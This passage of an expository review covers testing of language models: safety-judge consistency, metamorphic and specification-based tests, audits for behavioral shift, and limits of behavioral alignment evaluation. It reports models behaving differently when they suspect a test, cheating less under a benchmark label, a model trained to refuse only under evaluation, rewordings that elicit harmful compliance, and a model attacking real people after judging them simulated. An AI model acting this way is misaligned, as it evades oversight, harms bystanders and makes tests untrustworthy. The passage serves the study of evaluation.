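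1 − 5 × [0.4 × 0.035 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.434] = 0.28.

The other scores were 0.70 for GPT-5.4 mini, 0.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.47 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's score was between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how malformed replies were treated.

The weights are misleading. E has the largest weight but lowers DeepSeek's score by only 0.07 points, while U lowers it by 0.65, because E is usually a few percent and U is usually tens of percent. U is also a share of the flips, so it doesn't reflect how many there were. If a judge flips only once in thousands of comparisons, on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite, U is 100 percent and the score is zero. If it also flipped on nine ambiguous cases, U would drop to 10 percent and the score would rise to about 0.85, even though the judge would be less consistent.

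The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own priorities. They chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would be near zero. GPT-5.4 mini came first under almost all of the 2,000 random sets of weights they tried, but changing the weights doesn't solve the problem with U.

A judge's score can also change over time and with the policy. When the researchers repeated the measurements later with the same number of reruns, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, possibly because the provider had updated the model. With a differently structured policy, it was 0.66. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the small judges under the first policy (1.1 percent) and the highest under the second (6.1 percent). The paper recommends publishing the separate measurements together with the model version, the date and the policy. An organization that relies on a judge should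 test it with its own policy.

### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent

An invariance test is only as reliable as the claim that the change was harmless. Researchers could prove which code transformations a malware detector would ignore, but people have to judge whether two English policies are equivalent, and they can judge wrongly.

Two of the paper's own rewordings change the policy's meaning. The synonym version of the privacy clause forbids disclosing data "without confirmed consent", where the original required verified authorization. These differ because a court may authorize a disclosure without the consent of the person concerned. In the exception example, the original clause forbids sharing without authorization, and the new one adds that sharing with authorization is acceptable. That does not follow from the original, because another rule might still forbid it. A judge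 that changed its verdict in such a case could be reading the policy correctly.

These examples are illustrations, and the rewrites used in the experiment may be better. But the annotators also found all six dimensions preserved in 30 percent of the rewrites meant to change one. Either the model often failed to make the intended change, or the annotators overlooked it. Requiring three people to agree protects against one person's mistake, but not against a difference that all three miss. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, found that people also misjudge cases when a small clause changes the correct answer.

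Similar problems affect metamorphic tests of language models more widely. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reviews a study with Cho and colleagues that ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models appeared to fail 18 percent of the tests. The researchers checked more than 900 of these failures by hand and found about 62 percent were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the meaning too much or too little. For instance, a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognize, and replacing "great" with "superb" can make a film review more positive.

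Repeating a test doesn't expose a bad rewrite. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests nine more times. Only 21 percent of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46 percent of the false alarms caused by bad rewrites. A model that responds correctly to a change of meaning will do so every time. Subtracting jitter therefore removes random flips but leaves those caused by bad rewrites.

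Comparing outputs can also fail. *Text2NGAC* (2026) tested a system that turns written access rules into a formal policy. When the researchers reworded the rules, the output of a simpler, single-model version seemed to get much worse. About half of the drop came from the scoring, which counted the same action under a different verb as an error.

One remedy is to use changes that are guaranteed to preserve meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale but kept the description of each level. For example, if 5 had meant "excellent" and 1 "poor", 1 now meant "excellent" and 5 "poor". Converting the new ratings back should give the old ones, apart from the judge's normal variation between identical runs. The change affected every judge to some degree. This method doesn't require annotators to decide whether the two scales mean the same thing, but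 it covers only a narrow kind of variation.

Language models can also check the rewrites, much as they group answers by meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two models to check whether each paraphrase of a question kept its meaning and constraints, read naturally, and differed substantially in wording. The last requirement prevents a model from passing an invariance test just because the paraphrases are near-copies. But if the checking models miss the same distinctions as the model under test, the errors will go unnoticed.

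### Tests based on developers' safety claims

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, start from what developers have said about their own models. They took safety claims from the system cards (public safety reports) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and looked for inputs that would contradict them. The method works in four steps:

1. Extract the claims and decide which ones prompts can test.
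2. Match each testable claim with relevant prompts from a safety benchmark.
3. Reword the prompts automatically and look for cases in which the model refused the original but seems to comply with the new version.
4. Have people check that the request is still the same harmful request and that the model really complied.

The researchers found 56 claims and judged 29 testable with prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or evaluations that an outsider can't reproduce. The benchmark had relevant prompts for only 17 of the 29. A refusal test doesn't suit every claim. According to one system card, models would "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a case of compliance is consistent with that claim. Refusal was the right test for 11 claims, 9 of which had relevant prompts.

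Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original prompts. After 1,836 rewrites, automatic classifiers flagged 312 apparent failures, but humans confirmed only 19. These 19 contradicted 6 of the 9 claims.

In a general sample of 150 rewrites, 89.3 percent kept the harmful intent. Among the 312 apparent failures, only 28.2 percent clearly kept it. This difference is expected because a model should answer a request that has become harmless. Suppose that 893 of 1,000 rewrites are still harmful and 107 are not. If the model wrongly answers 1 percent of the harmful ones and rightly answers half of the harmless ones, there will be about 9 real failures and 54 false ones. Researchers who check only a general sample of their rewrites can therefore badly underestimate how many of their reported failures are false.

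Whether a confirmed failure contradicts a claim can depend on how broadly the claim is read. One claim counted as contradicted is that Claude Opus 4.8's tendency to abstain doesn't produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. This claim describes results on a particular set of questions about bias. Moshood and colleagues count a list of slurs, written in response to a different kind of request, as a counterexample. The list contradicts the claim if the claim covers everything the model writes, but not if it covers only answers to those questions. The three researchers agreed only moderately about which claims a failure to refuse would contradict.

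## Comparing whole models by their behavior

A test result describes only the version of a model that was tested, and a provider can update the model at any time, as may have happened to one of Weng and colleagues' safety judges. Repeating every test after every update is expensive, so developers and regulators want a cheaper way to check whether the new version still behaves like the old one. This requires a definition of sameness for whole models, since a new version may word every answer differently and still count as unchanged.

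*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a definition and a test for it. One intended user is a company that keeps fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) and wants to notice side effects. The other is a regulator that has certified a model and can examine the deployed version only by sending it prompts.

### Betting on a difference

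The audit uses a scoring function to rate each output for one behavior on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts two models as the same if their score distributions differ by no more than a tolerance ε. For toxicity, the scores came from Perspective API, a classifier whose score roughly estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. The audit compares whole distributions because models with the same average score can differ in important ways. A model that always scores 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 the tenth time, but only the second produces extremely toxic text.

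The test works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the models differ:

1. Send the same prompt to the old and the new model, and score the outputs. Call the scores b and b′.
2. Feed each score to a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts to give the old model's scores higher values than the new model's. Its values must stay between −q and q, for some q below 1/2.
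3. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
4. If the stake has reached 20, stop and report a change. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue with the next prompt.

The distance D between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If D is at most ε, the average factor in step 3 is at most (1 + ε) / e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5 percent, even if the auditor checks the result after each prompt and stops at any time. If D is greater than ε, the stake will eventually reach 20 if φ learns well enough.

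Suppose the difference measured by φ multiplies the stake by a constant 1.03 per prompt when the tolerance ε is 0, although real factors fluctuate. The stake passes 20 after 102 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01, it takes 154 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.03, the stake shrinks slightly after each prompt, so the test never reports a change.

Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when repeated this way. When Richter and colleagues ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch of outputs from unchanged models, it raised false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models. Their own test raised one false alarm in all 72 runs. These counts are too small to show much, so the proof is the better reason to trust the 5 percent limit.

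### Toxicity and translation

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. In the first, Richter and colleagues removed its safety training by fine-tuning it on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions along the way. In the second, they fine-tuned it on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or turning code into text, to see whether its toxicity changed as a side effect. The last two experiments compared Llama's translations from English into French and Spanish with those of Aya, a multilingual model.

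| Comparison | Tolerance ε | Repeats | Outputs per test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and ten versions without safety training | 0 | 48 per version | up to 2,000 | almost 80% detected, even for the closest versions |
| Three models, each compared with itself | 0 | 24 per model | up to 4,000 | false alarms in under 5% |
| Llama 3 8B and five versions tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | 24 per version | up to 4,000 | all detected |
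| Translation, Llama 3 8B and Aya 8B | 0.0072 | 32 | 100 | nearly all detected |
| Translation, Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B | 0.0604 | 10 | up to 600 | none detected |

All five sets of unrelated tasks made Llama more toxic. One of the resulting models was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

A tolerance of 0.0038 is the distance between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature. For translation, Richter and colleagues instead allowed as much change as adding worked examples to the prompt would cause. The examples hardly affected the small Llama model but changed the large one's results considerably, so the tolerance was about eight times as high for the large pair of models as for the small pair. Aya 35B's average translation score was 55 percent above Llama 3 70B's (0.1227 against 0.0792), yet the audit reported no change.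 This may well be correct by the chosen definition, since the examples raised Llama's score almost as much, but a user who never changes the prompt would probably disagree.

The scores are also the audit's observation function. If an update made a model more insulting about one nationality and less insulting about another, the distribution of toxicity scores could stay the same, and the audit would then miss the change. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, an audit with 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Nobody yet has a reliable scoring function for behaviors such as deception or deliberate underperformance.

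### Many small accepted updates

Like the tolerances that replace exact probabilistic bisimulation, the relation "differs by at most ε" is not transitive. The distance D obeys the triangle inequality, so after k updates that each change the model by at most ε, the latest model can be up to k × ε from the first.

Suppose that a company sets ε to 0.0038 and compares each new version with the one before. Every update moves the model by exactly 0.0038 in the same direction:

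| Updates so far | Distance from previous version | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.0038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.0038 | 0.076 |

All 20 updates pass the audit because each is within the tolerance. But 0.076 is the distance Richter and colleagues measured between Llama and the version trained to refuse less. If the updates pointed in different directions, some of the changes would cancel out, but a company that keeps training for the same goal can't rely on that.

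The company can prevent this drift by comparing every version with the original. The second update would then be at a distance of 0.0076, twice the tolerance, so it would be rejected. Any two accepted versions could still differ from each other by up to 0.0076. The company would have to keep the original model or a large store of its outputs. Intended improvements would also eventually use up the tolerance, and someone would then have to approve a new baseline, which would let the drift start again if the approval were a formality.

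Frequent audits also bring more false alarms. If nothing has changed and each of 20 independent audits has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent.

The distances are only rough. As Richter and colleagues trained φ on more outputs, the estimated distance between Llama and its altered versions increased, and it was still increasing when they ran out of data. A tolerance therefore has a clear meaning only when stated with the amount of data used to set it.

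### Equal in tests, different later

Even a perfect audit covers only the situations in which someone ran it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a formal relation called normative indistinguishability. It relates hypotheses about a model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior conforms to the intended goals and rules. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would act in every possible situation, given the interaction so far and any clue z about whether someone is testing it. A test procedure E covers a finite set of interactions. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E if

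P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that E can produce.

Because this demands exact equality, it is transitive, and for a given E it is a genuine equivalence relation. The paper's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes the model only in the finite set of interactions that E covers.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which the model's behavior depends on z.
- At least two hypotheses agree everywhere in that set and differ somewhere outside it.

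No test within E can therefore tell those two hypotheses apart. In the proof, the probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's responses. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so every transcript is equally likely under both. The result nearly restates the third assumption. It is harder to establish whether such a pair of hypotheses is realistic for actual models.

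Santos-Grueiro gives two examples. In the first, simulated agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. The test layouts always have blue guardrails, but only half of the later layouts do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated episodes, the first agent failed in 0.009 percent of the test cases and the second in 0.008 percent. In the later layouts, the first failed in 0.024 percent of cases and the second in 48.381 percent. The second agent can behave this way without any concept of a test because its habit depends on a feature the tests happen to share.

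The second example is a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. It did so every time on new requests, but when the announcements were reworded, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Under the reworded deployment announcements, it output "comply" once in 1,440 attempts, so a tester who tried only those wordings would almost never have seen the second behavior. The example proves that such a model can exist. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as evidence that a preference for simple solutions during training does not rule such models out, but this model was deliberately trained to behave this way, so the result does not show whether the behavior would arise without such training.

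The paper accepts that tests find real failures, screen out bad systems and measure performance within the conditions they cover. It also doesn't treat good behavior in a test as proof of deception. Santos-Grueiro objects only to concluding that a model is aligned in general because it passed a test.

Ordinary statistics can sometimes justify part of that step. If a tester draws 3,000 sessions at random from real use and finds no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, even without knowing the model's goals. But this calculation assumes that the model acts the same way in the sampled sessions as in all the others, and it may not if it picks up clues that it is being tested.

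A second result in the paper limits how much damage the clues can do. Let I be the information they carry about whether a session is a test, when tests and real sessions are equally common. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

√(2I).

If the clues carry no information, the model must behave the same way in both. But even weak clues allow some difference in behavior. With I = 0.01 (a fair coin toss carries 0.69 in the same units), the limit on that difference is 14 percentage points, although a model with such clues could identify tests correctly only about 57 percent of the time.

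### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often notice such clues. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model like this will mistake a test for ordinary work.

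The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model was certain it was being tested, that it behaved differently as a result, or that it suspects a test less often in real use. If a model breaks rules exactly when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 96 percent of both tests and real sessions, it breaks rules in 4 percent of each and the test result is accurate. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real sessions, it breaks rules in 90 percent of them, while the test still shows 4 percent. Whether the tester and user can treat the two contexts as the same therefore depends on how often the model suspects a test in real use.

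The comparison also depends on evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A model can be fully aware of tests and still be invariant. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how these choices changed, or by how much.

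*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and some runs began with an extra line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The labeled and unlabeled versions of the task were therefore clearly different contexts for Fable 5.2. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The unlabeled version was also a fairly conspicuous test, so Fable 5.2's cheating rate in real work may not be 34 percent.

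Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

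Newer models behaved better in this kind of situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Both explanations predict good behavior in tests, so more tests of the same kind will not show which is correct.

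### Grouping models by how they work

All the relations so far are behavioral. They group systems by what they do, while a mechanistic definition groups them by how they do it. Researchers use both kinds of definition for induction heads, which are language model components that help continue repeated patterns. After the sequence "A B … A", an induction head makes B more likely. The behavioral definition counts any component that does this on random sequences, while the mechanistic one counts only those that do it through a particular two-step computation. Components that meet the behavioral definition often have other functions too, so it is a poor guide to the effect of removing one.

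A mechanistic comparison would seem to require a full explanation of both networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid this. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they estimate this without writing down either algorithm:

1. Take network 1 and alter parts that do not affect its behavior on the task. The resulting variant should still use the same algorithm.
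2. Run network 1, its variant and network 2 on the same inputs, and record their internal activations. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's.
3. Score 1 if network 1 is at least as close to its own variant as to network 2, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same with the two networks exchanged. Repeat the whole procedure n times and add up the scores to get s.

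The result is a number called congruity:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks use unrelated algorithms, each is always closer to its own variant, so s = 2n and the congruity is 0. If they use the same algorithm, the other network is closer about half the time, so s is about n and the congruity is near 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so comparing their answers would barely have distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected the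 broader similarity between algorithms of the same type.

Sun and Toneva then tested published language models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve this task one way and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why. If results like these hold more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

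A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and punctuation. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend largely on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions.

The method still requires some knowledge of the networks' internals, because step 1 depends on knowing which parts are irrelevant to the task. For the sentences about John and Mary, that knowledge came from earlier studies. Someone also has to choose how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, so mechanistic definitions can be too coarse or too fine, just like behavioral ones. If the description treats the whole network as a single box, any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent, but if it includes every internal value, almost no two are.

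The regulator who can only send prompts has to use a behavioral definition. Such a definition also works when nobody understands the model, and it is the right choice when the policy concerns the behavior itself, since an insult is just as toxic whatever computation produced it. But it gives no basis for predicting behavior in new situations. A correct mechanistic account can provide one, but it requires access to the model's internals, and researchers can be wrong about the mechanism. A mechanistic definition can also cause false alarms. If an update replaced sorting with counting in the list task, a mechanistic audit would report a change that doesn't matter to a user who only wants the right answer.

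Santos-Grueiro argues that internal evidence could distinguish hypotheses that outputs cannot. A model that behaves well only in tests has to respond internally to some sign of a test, and an auditor might detect that response while the test is running. But a model that notices tests and behaves the same anyway would show a similar response. The auditor would therefore have to find out whether the response affects the model's behavior, and would still be examining the model on a limited set of inputs. Sun and Toneva compared the language models on 200 sentences, so their comparison cannot reveal an algorithm that a network uses only on other inputs.
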